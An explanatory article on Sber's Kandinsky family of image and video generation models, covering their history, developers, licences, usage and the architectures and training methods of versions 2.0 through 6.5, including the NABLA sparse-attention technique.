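# Kandinsky: Sber's text-to-image and text-to-video models

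## What is Kandinsky, who makes it and who uses it?

Kandinsky is a family of AI models that generate images and video from a written description. Sber, the Russian state-controlled banking group also known as Sberbank, develops them. The first Kandinsky model appeared in June 2022 and produced images of 256 by 256 pixels. Version 6.5, which Sber presented in November 2026, makes images and video clips of up to ten seconds, with speech and music, at a resolution of roughly 2,000 pixels across (2K). The models are named after the Russian abstract painter Wassily Kandinsky (1866–1944).

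A user types a prompt, usually in Russian or English, and gets back a picture or a video clip. Depending on the version, the models can also edit existing images: they can fill in an erased part of a photo, extend a picture beyond its edges, blend two pictures or animate a still photograph. Sber offers these functions to the public through its own apps and services. It has also released many of the underlying models for free, so developers can run them on their own machines without dealing with the bank.

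### The organisations behind the models

A small group with ties to academia made the early models. *Kandinsky* (Razzhigaev, Shakhmatov et al., 2023) describes version 2.1. Eight of its ten authors listed Sber AI, the bank's AI research unit, as an affiliation. Four listed AIRI, a Russian institute for AI research, and two listed Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow. Some had more than one affiliation. Andrey Kuznetsov and Denis Dimitrov belonged to both Sber AI and AIRI, while the first author, Anton Razzhigaev, belonged to AIRI and Skoltech but not to Sber. No author listed SberDevices, the Sber company that makes smart speakers and other consumer electronics, though it may still have had a part in version 2.1.

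Denis Dimitrov led the Sber AI team that trained Malevich (Kandinsky's forerunner), Kandinsky 1.0 and versions 2.0 to 2.2, according to YaTalks' conference biography, *Denis Dimitrov*. He now heads Kandinsky Lab, the Sber department that builds the current models, and is a scientific consultant at AIRI, according to Startup Village's *Denis Dimitrov*.

Kandinsky Lab signs its technical reports as a group and lists the names at the end. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) credits 36 contributors. Eleven months later, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) credits more than 80, with separate teams for tasks such as pre-training, distillation, captioning and evaluation. The acknowledgements include a data-labelling team, the cloud company Cloud.ru, a model risk management team and Anton Frolov, the Sberbank senior vice-president in charge of generative AI.

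AIRI is still involved, though its visible share of the work is smaller. Dinkelaker (2026), in *Сбер представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео*, reports that AIRI researchers worked with Sber on KandiShop, a method for version 6.5 that carries a person's face from a photograph into a generated image. The article is paid advertising by Sberbank, so it is best read as the company's own account. The reports on 5.0 and 6.0 list no affiliations, so it is hard to tell how many of the other contributors also work at the institute.

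### How such a model works

Malevich and Kandinsky 1.0 were autoregressive models. They built an image piece by piece in a fixed order, predicting each piece from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word.

Every version of Kandinsky since 2.0 is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. In training, the developers add a random amount of noise to a real picture and have the network estimate what they added. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture emerges. Each step means running a large network again, so speed depends largely on the number of steps. Kandinsky 3.0 took 50 steps. Kandinsky Flash, which Sber made from it by distillation (training a faster model to reproduce a slower model's output in fewer steps), takes 4. Since version 5.0 the lab has used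 flow matching, a training method in which the model learns the velocity that carries noise to data, but the model still turns noise into a picture step by step.

Denoising raw pixels would take a great deal of computation, so the models work on a latent, the compressed form of an image or video, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. On its page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Kandinsky Lab says its KVAE 2.0 compression networks for video shrink time by a factor of 4, and height and width by a factor of 8 or 16. With a factor of 8, a frame of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128, and four frames become about one, so the denoising network has about 256 times fewer positions to handle. Compression also loses detail, which the decoder has to reinvent. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that decoding was the main limit on the quality of their images, so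 they trained their own decoder.

A text encoder, a language network, turns the prompt into numbers that guide generation. Kandinsky 2.0 had two multilingual encoders and could take prompts in 101 languages. In version 5.0, the encoder reads at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the lab blames this limit for most of the model's lag behind some competitors in following prompts.

Kandinsky versions 2.x and 3.x denoise with a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the latent in stages to capture the overall composition and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Versions 4.0 and later use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into small patches and compares them with one another through attention. This suits video, where a face in the first second has to match the same face in the last. But if every patch attends to every other, the number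 of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, so a clip twice as long needs about four times as many.

### The versions

The dates, sizes and outputs in this table for versions up to 5.0 come from the history of the model family in the *Kandinsky 5.0* report. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network.

| Version | Date | Size | Output | Licence of public weights |
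|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malevich (ruDALL-E XL) | Nov 2021 | 1.3 | images, 256×256 | public, licence not given |
| 1.0 | June 2022 | 12 | images, 256×256 | no release linked |
| 2.0 | Nov 2022 | 2 | images, 512×512 | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.1 | Apr 2023 | 3.3 | images, 768×768 | Apache 2.0 |
| 2.2 | July 2023 | 4.8 | images, 1,024 pixels; 4-second animations | Apache 2.0 |
| 3.0 | Nov 2023 | 11.9 | images | Apache 2.0 |
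| Video 1.0 | Nov 2023 | 17.5 | 8-second video, 512×512 | Apache 2.0 |
| 3.1 | Apr 2024 | 15.5 | images | Apache 2.0 |
| Video 1.1 | May 2024 | not given | 5.5-second video | Apache 2.0 |
| 4.0 | Dec 2024 | 17.5 | images; 12-second video | partial release |
| 4.1 | June 2025 | 14 | images | no release linked |
| 5.0 | Nov 2025 | 6 (image); 2 and 19 (video) | images; 10-second video | MIT |
| 6.0 Video | Oct 2026 | 3 and 29 | 5-second video with sound, Full HD after upscaling | MIT |
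| 6.5 | Nov 2026 | not given | 2K images; 10-second video with sound, up to 2K | upscaling models only |

The figures in the size column are not directly comparable, because Sber has not always counted the same parts. The 3.3 billion parameters of version 2.1 cover the whole system, including text encoders, and the U-Net, its denoising network, accounts for only 1.22 billion. For version 3.0, immers.cloud's *Kandinsky 3.0*, a server-rental company's catalogue entry, lists about 3 billion for the U-Net out of roughly 12 billion. The 29 billion of the larger 6.0 model covers only the denoising network, with 19 billion for pictures, 5 billion for sound and 5 billion for the links between them. The denoising network has therefore grown more than twentyfold since version 2.1, although the figures in the table show only a ninefold increase. Much of that growth came with the move from images to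 video.

The amount of training data did not rise steadily either. Kandinsky 1.0 was trained on 120 million image-text pairs, and version 2.0 on a billion. The first video model had only 220,000 clip-text pairs, though it built on the image model Kandinsky 3.0. Its successor half a year later had 4.6 million.

### Open weights and licences

Sber has released most versions with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them under a stated licence. Razzhigaev and colleagues published version 2.1 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, and argued that releasing the trained models set theirs apart from other top performers. Sber released the later image and video models of that period under the same licence, according to ai-forever's *Kandinsky3.1*, the download page on Sber AI's Hugging Face account, and the *KandinskyVideo* entry for the video code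 on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Sber shared less of Kandinsky's fourth generation than of earlier ones. GitVerse's *Kandinsky 4.0* (2024), the model's page on a Russian code-hosting site, lists two releases on 13 December 2024: a distilled text-to-video model and a model that adds sound to a finished clip. The full text-to-video model was labelled "Coming Soon". The lab's own history has no download link for version 4.1.

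Sber returned to full release with version 5.0. Hipolito (2025) reported in *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* that Sber opened the model's weights in November 2025, together with new language and speech models. The lab published checkpoints (saved states of a model) from several stages of training as well as the finished model, so other researchers can start from an earlier stage and refine it in their own way. It also switched from the Apache 2.0 licence to the MIT licence, which changes little for most users. Both permit commercial use and modification, but Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent grant and requires changed files to be marked. In practice, it matters more that a downloaded model runs outside Sber's control and that the lab chose to release 5.0 without built-in content filters.

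The weights and code of Kandinsky 6.0 Video are also public under the MIT licence. In a statement carried by NewsProm.Ru's *Видео со звуком теперь можно создавать в ГигаЧате* (2026), Frolov said that Sber was giving the model to developers free and without restrictions. The lab has also adapted the software so that both sizes of the model can run on consumer graphics cards with 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Otherwise, the open weights of a 29-billion-parameter model would be useful mainly to companies and well-equipped laboratories.

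Sber has not released the weights of version 6.5 so far. It presented the model at its AI Journey conference, together with the language model GigaChat 4, according to Ведомости's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). The only open release in the announcement was Kandinsky SR 2.0, a pair of models that sharpen and enlarge existing images and video. Anyone who wants the ten-second clips of 6.5 has to use Sber's service, while the open 6.0 model stops at five seconds. Sber may still release the weights, since it announced the model only on 26 November.

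Sber continues to release Kandinsky models and tools. On 30 November the Kandinsky team made KVAE 3.0, a set of components for building video and sound generators, openly available, according to CNews' *Разработчикам открыли новые инструменты для создания нейросетей с генерацией видео и звука* (2026). Two days later Sber released Kandinsky WM 1.5, an open "world model", which generates video of how an environment develops and can serve as a simulator. Sber demonstrated it with a driving simulator, according to CNews' *Сбербанк выпустил открытую модель мира Kandinsky WM 1.5* (2026).

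As of June 2026, the lab's Hugging Face page offered 63 models and no datasets. Outsiders can run and modify Kandinsky, but they cannot inspect the full collection of images and videos used to train it or repeat the training from scratch.

The lab distributes its models mainly through two American services, Hugging Face and GitHub. The United States imposed sanctions on Sberbank in 2022, yet the October 2026 report on Kandinsky 6.0 still refers developers to both.

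### From Fusion Brain to GigaChat

In 2023 there were two ways to use Kandinsky without installing anything, both free. The Fusion Brain website had an image editor where users typed a prompt in Russian or English, picked one of five picture formats and received an image. They could then erase part of the image and have the model fill the gap, or extend the picture by moving a frame past its edge and having the model paint the empty part. A bot in the messaging app Telegram handled other functions, such as merging two images or producing variations of one.

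Sber first released Kandinsky 3.1 to a restricted group of artists, designers and bloggers, according to TechPlugged's *Sber presents a new version of Kandinsky*, which reproduces Sber's announcement. The model's public description on Hugging Face, *Kandinsky-3*, links to a web generator and the Telegram bot. *Kandinsky 3* (Arkhipkin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2024) also describes a public demonstration system in which anyone could try all the functions.

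Since then, GigaChat, Sber's AI assistant, has become the main place to use Kandinsky. www1.ru's *Now speaks Russian* (2025) reported that when Sber added Cyrillic lettering to the image model in October 2025, people could try it in the Kandinsky bot on Telegram and in GigaChat's bots. In June 2026, Sber added tools to GigaChat for editing images and combining several photos into one picture, according to CNews' *В Kandinsky теперь можно создавать картинку из нескольких фото* (2026). It added free generation of videos with sound that October.

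In GigaChat, Kandinsky 6.5 makes images inside the chat and video in a separate tab. A user can upload photos of a presenter, a product and a shop, and the model combines them in a single scene. Users can also set the first and last frames of a clip and have the model generate the frames in between. The images are generated at 2K, and GigaChat can enlarge them to 4K. Developers can enlarge images up to 8K with the open version of the enlarging model.

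It is unclear whether Fusion Brain still operates. Sber's announcements of October and November 2026 directed the public to GigaChat and did not mention the site. A research group, FusionBrain Lab, still uses the name. Kandinsky Lab thanked the group in its report on 5.0, and Kuznetsov, one of the authors from 2023, is a member.

### How many people use it

The best-documented usage figures are download counts, and they are patchy. Hugging Face shows two unlabelled numbers beside each model, apparently recent downloads and "likes". On 30 April 2024, the apparent download counts on the page of Kandinsky Community, an account that hosts versions 2.2 and 3, were 43,300 for the decoder of version 2.2, 34,200 for its image prior and 12,800 for Kandinsky 3. The prior is a separate model that predicts an image embedding, a numerical summary of a picture, from a text embedding. Generating a picture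 from text with version 2.2 takes both the prior and the decoder, so the two larger counts must largely cover the same installations, and adding them would overstate use. Automated systems that repeatedly download a model can also inflate the counts.

The numbers on Kandinsky Lab's page were far lower on 23 June 2026. Of the ten models displayed, a component for compressing images had the highest number, 285, and three version 5.0 video models had between 28 and 36 each. The comparison is weak because the page showed only ten of 63 models, not necessarily the most popular, and the lab has split version 5.0 into many separate downloads. Video models also need a much more powerful computer than the 2023 image models, so fewer people can try them at home. The code repository for the older video models had 184 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and 20 forks (copies made for further work).

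None of this covers people who use Kandinsky through GigaChat, since they download nothing. They may well be the larger group by now, because the service is free and requires no technical skill. In its advertisement for 6.5, Sber lists its intended customers, including marketers, bloggers, small shops, film studios, teachers and families who want to animate old photographs, but it does not disclose how many it has.

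## How do the image models turn a text into a picture?

Razzhigaev and colleagues tried out Kandinsky 2.1 with the prompt "astronaut riding a horse". The picture a Kandinsky model produces from such a prompt depends on its text encoder, denoising network and decoder. Sber's developers have replaced each of these parts at least once since 2022, usually to make the picture match the prompt better or look more like a photograph.

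### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: predicting the picture's embedding first

In Kandinsky 2.0, the two multilingual text encoders, XLMR-CLIP and mT5-small, guided the U-Net directly. But a text embedding only loosely specifies a picture, since the same four words can describe a cartoon or a photograph, a desert or the surface of the Moon. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that guiding the U-Net with an image embedding produced better pictures.

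The developers took these embeddings from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. One network encodes text and the other encodes images, as vectors in comparable spaces, so the vector for a photo of a horse is close to the vector for the words "a horse". During training, the developers could compute the image embedding from the real picture. When a user types a prompt, no picture exists yet, so a component called the image prior predicts what its embedding would be.

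In version 2.1, two text encoders process the prompt separately. CLIP's encoder turns it into a text embedding, from which the prior, a transformer with a billion parameters, predicts an image embedding. The U-Net receives this image embedding and the output of the second encoder, XLMR, as it denoises the latent. The decoder, which Sber adapted from an existing design called MoVQ, matches each cell of the latent to an entry in a learned codebook before it rebuilds the image.

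The prior also made some kinds of editing easy. When a user uploaded a photo, the system could produce variations of it by using the photo's embedding in place of a predicted one. It could also blend two pictures by combining their embeddings. Version 2.2 kept the design, raised the resolution and added ControlNet, which controls a picture's layout with a second image, such as an outline.

### How good was version 2.1?

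The 2023 paper's main measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a distance between the statistics of real and generated images. An image-recognition network first converts every picture into a list of features. The evaluator then computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of those features for the real pictures (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

FID is zero when the statistics are identical, so lower is better. It does not measure whether a picture fits its caption. A model that drew a bus for the horse caption and a horse for the bus caption would get the same score as one that drew both correctly.

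The table gives the paper's scores on COCO-30K, a standard set of 30,000 captioned photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels.

| Model | Weights | FID |
|---|---|---|
| eDiff-I | closed | 6.95 |
| Imagen | closed | 7.27 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | open | 8.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | open | 8.59 |
| GigaGAN | closed | 9.09 |
| DALL-E 2 | closed | 10.39 |
| GLIDE | open | 12.24 |
| IF | open | 15.10 |
| Kandinsky 1.0 | open | 15.40 |
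| DALL-E | closed | 17.89 |
| Malevich | open | 20.00 |

These scores are now out of date, and even in 2023 Kandinsky's lead among open models was uncertain. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured IF's score themselves. IF's developers had reported 7.19, which would have put IF ahead.

The team tried several priors. The simplest, a single linear layer, gave the best FID, 8.03. The billion-parameter diffusion prior scored 9.86, worse than Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it did best in human ratings and on an automatic measure of how well pictures match their prompts, which capture qualities that FID does not. Without any prior, FID rose to 25.92, so the prior clearly helped.

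Surprisingly, a linear prior trained on just 500 pictures of cats still handled the astronaut prompt well. The team took this as a sign that CLIP's text and image embeddings are related almost linearly.

### Version 3.0: a bigger text encoder and no prior

Kandinsky 3.0 dropped the prior. Arkhipkin, Filatov and colleagues wanted a simpler system that understood prompts better (*Kandinsky 3.0 Technical Report*, 2023). They put most of the added parameters into the text encoder, which grew about fourteenfold, from 0.62 billion parameters in version 2.2 to 8.6 billion, while the U-Net grew only about two and a half times.

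The new encoder is the part of Flan-UL2 that reads text. Flan-UL2 is a Google language model that was also trained on many written instructions, and the team found that this extra training improved the pictures. The U-Net now works from the text directly, through cross-attention layers that weigh the words separately for each region of the latent. The region with the rider can depend mainly on "astronaut" and the region below it on "horse". A single image embedding has to compress the whole scene into one vector, which can easily lose relations such as who is riding whom.

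The team ran about 500 experiments to settle on the U-Net. They found that a deeper network with fewer parameters learned better than a shallower one with more. They used attention only at the coarser levels, where the latent is small. They also considered MaxViT, which is built almost entirely from transformer blocks. It classified images better than their other candidates but generated them poorly. Sber did switch to transformers a year later, with version 4.0.

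Without the prior, Kandinsky lost its built-in way of blending pictures. The developers restored the function with an add-on, IP-Adapter, which feeds the embedding of an uploaded picture into the U-Net.

### Flash and version 3.1: from 50 steps to 4

Each of Kandinsky 3.0's 50 steps runs the U-Net twice, once with the prompt and once without. The system then exaggerates the difference between the two results, which pulls the picture towards the prompt. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, doubles the computation needed for each step.

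Kandinsky Flash needs four passes in total. Arkhipkin and colleagues made it with adversarial diffusion distillation, which trains the fast model against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The fast model learns both to reproduce the slow model's output and to fool the discriminator. For the discriminator, the team reused the first half of Kandinsky 3.0's own U-Net, froze it and trained only small additions to it. Because that network already works on latents, they did not have to decode each picture during training, which would have taken too much memory at full resolution. They trained on 100,000 attractive pictures picked by hand.

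It is unclear how much time this saves. The 2023 report gives a speed-up of almost 20 times, while *Kandinsky 3*, the 2024 paper, gives 3 times. The drop from 100 passes to 4 fits the higher figure better. The lower figure may describe the whole system, since distillation does not speed up the text encoder or the decoder.

Flash made prettier pictures than the original but followed prompts less well. Version 3.1 combines the two models. Kandinsky 3.0 first generates the complete picture, so that the astronaut ends up on the horse. The system then adds noise to it, up to the level of the second of Flash's four steps, and Flash removes that noise in two steps. This is enough to redo textures and lighting but leaves most of the composition in place. (The 2023 report uses the name "3.1" for the distilled model alone. The lab's later history uses "Flash" for that model and "3.1" for the combination.)

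By then the developers had stopped using FID to compare their models, because at this level of quality it no longer tracked improvements that people could see. For the 2024 paper, they asked 12 people aged 19 to 45, among them an economist, a lawyer and a historian, to compare pictures side by side. Five of the 12 judged each pair, choosing which picture matched the prompt better and which had better visual quality. The prompts came from DrawBench, a public test set.

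The raters' votes confirmed the trade-off. They preferred the look of Flash's images but judged that it understood prompts less well, while the combined version looked better than the base model and followed prompts about as well. The paper also calls Kandinsky competitive with Midjourney 5.2, DALL-E 3 and SDXL, an open model from the makers of Stable Diffusion. For that comparison, however, a separate language model expanded Kandinsky's short prompts into detailed ones, a step that the same raters found improved visual quality considerably on its own. The result is therefore better evidence about the full service than about the image model, and it comes from a small panel of 12 raters.

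### Version 5.0: a transformer and flow matching

The denoising network in Kandinsky 5.0 Image Lite has 6 billion parameters. The main text encoder is Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that reads both text and images. The system wraps the prompt in an instruction to describe the picture's colours, shapes, textures and spatial relations. A small refining network then adapts the encoder's output. CLIP is still used, but only to supply one vector that summarises the whole prompt.

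The denoising network, CrossDiT, is a diffusion transformer with 50 blocks. In each block, self-attention first compares the patches of the latent with one another, so that the horse's front legs match its back legs. Cross-attention then connects the patches to the words of the prompt, and finally a small feed-forward network processes each patch separately. Version 4.0 instead joined text and image into one sequence, which slowed training considerably, according to the *Kandinsky 5.0* report.

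The training method changed too. In the usual form of flow matching, the developers mix a real picture x with random noise ε in a proportion set by the time t, which runs from 0 to 1:

z = (1 − t)·ε + t·x

The straight path from noise ε to picture x has the velocity x − ε. The network receives only the mixture z, the time and the prompt, and training minimises the squared error of its velocity prediction. To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a short step in the predicted direction. The same noisy mixture could have come from many different pictures, so early predictions are averages and the actual path curves, which is why the model still needs many steps. Kandinsky Lab's model card lists 100 passes through the network and 13 seconds per picture on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip.

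The lab trained the model on more than 500 million images, in three stages of rising resolution: 400,000 training steps at around 256 pixels, 200,000 at around 512 and 200,000 at around 1,024. Based on the batch sizes in the report, the model processed about 4.4 billion images, counting repeats, nearly three quarters of them at the lowest resolution. It thus learns most of what it knows about objects and scenes from small images, which take less computation, and learns fine detail later.

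### Fine-tuning by averaging

After this broad training, the lab wanted to teach the model what a good picture looks like. Annotators, some with a background in art or cinematography, chose 153,000 images from about 10 million candidates. They judged lighting, composition, the position of the horizon and whether a picture looked natural.

Continuing the training on all 153,000 images did not make the pictures look like photographs, and it made the model worse at following prompts and drawing letters. The lab therefore split the images into nine themes, such as people, nature and food, and each theme into two to nine narrower groups. It trained a separate copy of the model on each group and stopped when distorted shapes or odd colours appeared. It then averaged the copies within each theme, parameter by parameter, weighting each copy by the square root of the number of images in its group,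 so a group four times as large counted twice as much. Finally, it averaged the nine resulting models into one.

Averaging works because all the copies start from the same model and stay fairly close to it. The average keeps what they all learned, while the quirks each picked up from its own small group partly cancel out. The lab saw this most clearly in its video models, where the single-theme copies were prone to visible errors but their average was stable. For images, evaluators preferred the averaged model in side-by-side tests.

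### Reward training without human votes

The last stage used a reward model, a network that scores pictures so that the generator can learn from the scores. Developers usually train one on thousands of human choices between two pictures. Kandinsky Lab instead ranked pictures by where they came from. It assumed that a real image from the hand-picked set was better than the fine-tuned model's output for the same prompt, and that the fine-tuned model's output was better than that of the model before fine-tuning.

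From such pairs, a version of Qwen2.5-VL learned to answer whether the first of two pictures was better. The reward R is the probability it gives to "Yes". The lab then had the image model generate a picture, paired it with the real image for the same prompt and adjusted the model to reduce this loss:

L = 1 − R + β·KL, with β = 0.02

If the reward model gives the generated picture a 30% chance of being better than the real one, the first part of the loss is 0.7. The KL term measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the fine-tuned version by summing the squared differences between their velocities. It discourages the model from producing strange pictures that happen to score well. The lab applied the correction only through the last ten steps of generation, which saves memory. The correction mainly affects how a picture looks, since its composition is largely settled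 by then.

The ranking saves a great deal of money and time because the lab already had the real images and could generate the others automatically. But it can be wrong about individual pictures. If the older model puts the astronaut on the horse and the fine-tuned one puts him beside it, the fine-tuned model's picture still ranks higher. The reward model may also learn to score pictures mainly by signs that they were generated, such as overly smooth skin, and give little weight to the prompt. Its accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal this problem, since those pairs are ranked by the same assumption. Because the real images always rank highest, the method also pushes the generator towards the taste of the people who chose them. The report shows sample pictures in which the later versions look more realistic, but gives no separate human vote on the gain from this stage.

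### Editing, and the comparison with rivals

Kandinsky 5.0 Image Editing shares the first two training stages and then learns from about 150 million pairs of pictures. The lab found these pairs by searching 240 million existing images for pictures that were similar but not identical, such as the same person in different clothes, rather than by altering photos. A language model then wrote the instruction that would turn one picture into the other. The network receives the original picture alongside the noisy latent, and the text encoder also receives the original. In one example from the model card, a user asks for a different hat and gets a cowboy hat.

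The lab compared Image Lite with two open models, FLUX.1 [dev] from the German company Black Forest Labs and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Evaluators preferred Image Lite for visual quality and found it competitive at following prompts. In a similar test, Kandinsky's editing model was competitive with the two companies' editing models. These results are encouraging for a fairly small model, since *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on another image generator, lists FLUX.1 [dev] at 12 billion parameters and Qwen-Image at 20 billion. But the tests were simplified, and the lab ran them itself. For Image Lite, it used its own prompts, which Sber's language model Giga Max had expanded.

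Newer models have also overtaken FLUX.1 [dev], so beating it means less than it did in 2025. In *Mage-Flow*'s tests, it scored below its successor, FLUX.2 [dev], on every measure, and below LongCat-Image and Z-Image-Base on nearly all of them, although these two have only 6 billion parameters each, like Kandinsky. Independent rankings would help, but they often omit Kandinsky. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), a test from the Qwen team, covers 18 image models but not Kandinsky.

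### Cyrillic lettering and version 6.5

Lettering is hard for image models because a small error that would pass unnoticed in a horse's mane turns one letter into another. It is still the weakest skill of nearly all image models, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field. Kandinsky 5.0's main training set also contained little lettering, because the lab had removed pictures with a lot of text to keep subtitles and captions out of the results.

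For the Cyrillic update of October 2025, Sber's developers used more than 10 million images with printed and handwritten Russian text, then fine-tuned the model on examples that designers and artists had checked. The model draws the letters without a separate text module. www1.ru reported that the model wrote "without errors" but also that it had trouble with long inscriptions, mixtures of Cyrillic and Latin letters, and prompts that describe the object or background in detail.

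Version 6.5 Image, from November 2026, adds simple infographics and renders headlines more reliably, according to Dinkelaker. When a prompt names a famous person or character, the system can search for a reference picture and work from it, so it no longer relies only on what the model learned in training.

The other main addition is KandiShop, AIRI's method for preserving faces, which Компьютерра (2026) describes in *Новый метод возвращает генеративным изображениям узнаваемые лица и читаемые этикетки*. The researchers noticed that image models can copy a face almost perfectly when that is their only task, but blur its features when they must also generate a new pose and setting. KandiShop therefore corrects the face after the picture is finished. It cuts out and enlarges the face, then rotates and scales the user's photo until the eyes line up. The network redraws the cut-out in two parallel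 processes, one that follows the scene's lighting and pose and one that follows the photo, and repeatedly merges the two. The corrected face then goes back into the picture. The same procedure works for small print on packaging.

In a test on 100 faces, KandiShop raised the likeness score of FLUX.2 klein, a small open model, from 52% to 75%, and that of Google's Nano Banana Pro from 57% to 76%. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 86% without KandiShop. On product labels, FLUX.2 klein with KandiShop scored 0.84 out of 1 for text recognition, slightly above GPT Image 2's 0.82. The method needs no retraining, so Sber could easily add it to Kandinsky, but these figures come from other companies' models. Sber's announcement doesn't include a comparable score for 6.5 Image, or its size or architecture. The lab's previous release, *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, still used CrossDiT and flow matching, so 6.5 Image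 may well do the same.

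## How do the video models work, and how good are they?

A video model has to generate every frame well and keep the frames consistent, so that a galloping horse has the same markings from start to finish. Sber's developers first built video models by extending an image model. Since 2024 they have used transformers that compare patches across the whole clip.

### From keyframes to transformers

Kandinsky Video 1.0 (November 2023) was built around the image model Kandinsky 3.0. According to *FusionFrames* (2023), the paper on the system, the developers froze the image model and added new layers that handle time. The image model could already generate a picture of a horse, so the new layers mainly had to learn how a horse moves. This helps explain how the team could train them on only 220,000 pairs of video clips and text.

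The system first generated keyframes, which set out the main events of the clip. A separate network then filled in the frames between them to smooth the motion. Arkhipkin and colleagues based both networks on the weights of Kandinsky 3.0. The interpolation network was more than three times faster than other popular designs, but an eight-second clip at 512 by 512 pixels still took about three minutes. The system could also easily miss a quick action that fell between two keyframes.

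In version 1.1 (May 2024), Kandinsky 3.0 generated only the first frame and the video model continued from there. Clips shrank to 5.5 seconds, but the training set grew about twentyfold and a vision-language model wrote its captions. Version 4.0 (December 2024) was the first version to use a diffusion transformer, and it introduced clips of up to 12 seconds and a way to add sound to a finished clip. In the lab's own tests, it beat four open models of the time, including CogVideoX-1.5 and Mochi 1.0. For version 4.1 (June 2025), the lab fine-tuned the model on material that artists picked by hand. The lab's history of the family describes 4.1 as an image model, but there was also a 4.1 Video model, which the lab later used as a baseline for version 5.0.

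### How the lab trained version 5.0

Kandinsky 5.0 Video comes in two sizes, Lite with 2 billion parameters and Pro with 19 billion. Both use the same CrossDiT network and flow matching as the image model. The lab trained them on more than 250 million scenes, each 2 to 60 seconds long. Software cut the scenes from longer videos at each change of shot, and filters then removed those with watermarks, a lot of on-screen text, almost no movement or very abrupt changes.

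Training started with small still images and moved on to larger and longer videos. The table shows the number of training steps and the approximate resolution in pixels at each stage.

| Stage | Lite | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 | 220,000 | 200,000 |
| Video, 256 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Video up to 5 seconds, 512 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Video up to 10 seconds, 512 | 10,000 | – |
| Video up to 5 seconds, 1,024 | – | 22,500 |
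| Video up to 10 seconds, 1,024 | – | 10,000 |

The lab also reduced the batch size as the clips grew. Pro therefore processed roughly 530 million samples in its first video stage, counting repeats, but only about 3 million in its last. It learned about motion mostly from small clips, which take far less compute to process.

One network handles both text-to-video and image-to-video, using a mask that marks each frame 0 if the model has to generate it and 1 if it is already finished. When a user types a prompt, every frame starts as noise with a mask of 0. When a user uploads a photo, the system puts the clean photo first, marks it 1 and fills the remaining frames with noise. In Pro's video stages, 77% of the training tasks were text-to-video, 21% image-to-video and 2% single images. The lab then fine-tuned separate image-to-video versions.

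Version 6.0 uses a similar mask. When the lab set it to 1 everywhere in an experiment, the model almost stopped removing noise. The model also receives a code for each frame's position in time, and when the lab gave the reference picture the code of a later moment, the model used the picture at that point in the clip.

For the final fine-tuning, the lab used about 2,800 hand-picked videos and 45,000 images. As with the image model, it trained copies of the model on separate themes and averaged their weights.

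### Why long videos are expensive, and what NABLA does

In full self-attention, the transformer computes a score for every pair of latent patches, or tokens, so S tokens need S² scores. A five-second clip at 512 by 768 pixels has about 48,000 tokens. A clip with 64,000 tokens needs about 4.1 billion scores in every attention head of every layer, each time the network runs.

Most of these scores are close to zero. A patch of sky in the first second has little to do with a hoof in the fifth. Mikhailov, Letunovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *NABLA*, describe how Kandinsky Lab finds the pairs that matter without computing all of them:

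1. The system groups neighbouring tokens into blocks of 64 (8 by 8) and averages each block. The 64,000 tokens become 1,000 blocks.
2. It computes attention between the block averages, which takes only 1,000², or 1 million, scores.
3. For each block, it sorts the scores and keeps the highest ones until they add up to a set share of the total.
4. It computes full attention only inside the block pairs that it has kept.

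At 90% sparsity, the system keeps a tenth of the block pairs, or 100,000. Each contains 64 × 64 = 4,096 token pairs, so the system computes about 410 million detailed scores instead of 4.1 billion. The selected pairs differ between attention heads and between videos. The team had tried a fixed pattern, in which each token attends only to a window around it, but poorly chosen windows could make the same object appear twice in a picture. NABLA can still add such a window to its selection to prevent visible borders between blocks.

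Cutting the number of attention scores tenfold speeds up the whole model by less than ten times, because attention is only part of the work. Mikhailov and colleagues tested NABLA on Wan 2.1, an Alibaba video model with 14 billion parameters, using four H100 chips. Generation time fell from 8.35 minutes to 4.02 at 80% sparsity, and to 3.07 at 92.5% sparsity, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Both results are consistent with a model that originally spent about two thirds of its time on attention, with the rest of the work unchanged.

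The evidence on quality is good but less complete than the lab's summary suggests. *Kandinsky 5.0* reports a 2.7-fold speedup for both training and generation and cites human evaluation in support. In the NABLA paper, training was only 1.46 times faster, and the 50 participants judged the version with 80% sparsity, which is about twice as fast as full attention. They found it roughly as good as full attention: 18% of judgments favoured NABLA, 20% favoured full attention and most of the rest rated both good. The evidence for the fastest setting comes from automatic scores instead. Its total on VBench, a standard video test, was almost unchanged (83.16 to 83.17), but its score for scenes with several objects fell from 70.6 to 66.2.

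Kandinsky 5.0 uses NABLA for ten-second clips and for high resolution, and full attention for the rest.

### From 100 network evaluations to 16

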